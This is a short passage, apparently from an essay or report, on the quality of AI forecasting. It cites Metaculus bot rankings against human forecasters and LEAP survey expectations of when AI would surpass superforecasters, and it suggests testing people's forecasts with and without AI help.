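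AI forecasting help varies a great deal in quality. In the summer contest, the ten best bots nearly matched the Pros, but the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots, built on a general-purpose Claude model, finished 33rd among 1,130 people in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. That is in the top 3%, but the bot also ranked 33rd among the 54 people who answered more than three quarters of the questions. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about AGI may not get a superforecaster's opinion, although Alexander expects general-purpose models to match the best humans by the end of 2026.

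People may not think to ask an AI about their own AI timelines. When LEAP's organisers asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. AI had roughly matched that score by July 2026. Someone who expects AI to forecast worse than skilled people until 2033 has little reason to consult it.

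If people start using AI to help them forecast, researchers will need to test them both with and without it. People who have learned from an AI to look for similar past cases should still forecast better on their own, while those who have only copied its numbers will go back to their old forecasts or to the last number they remember.
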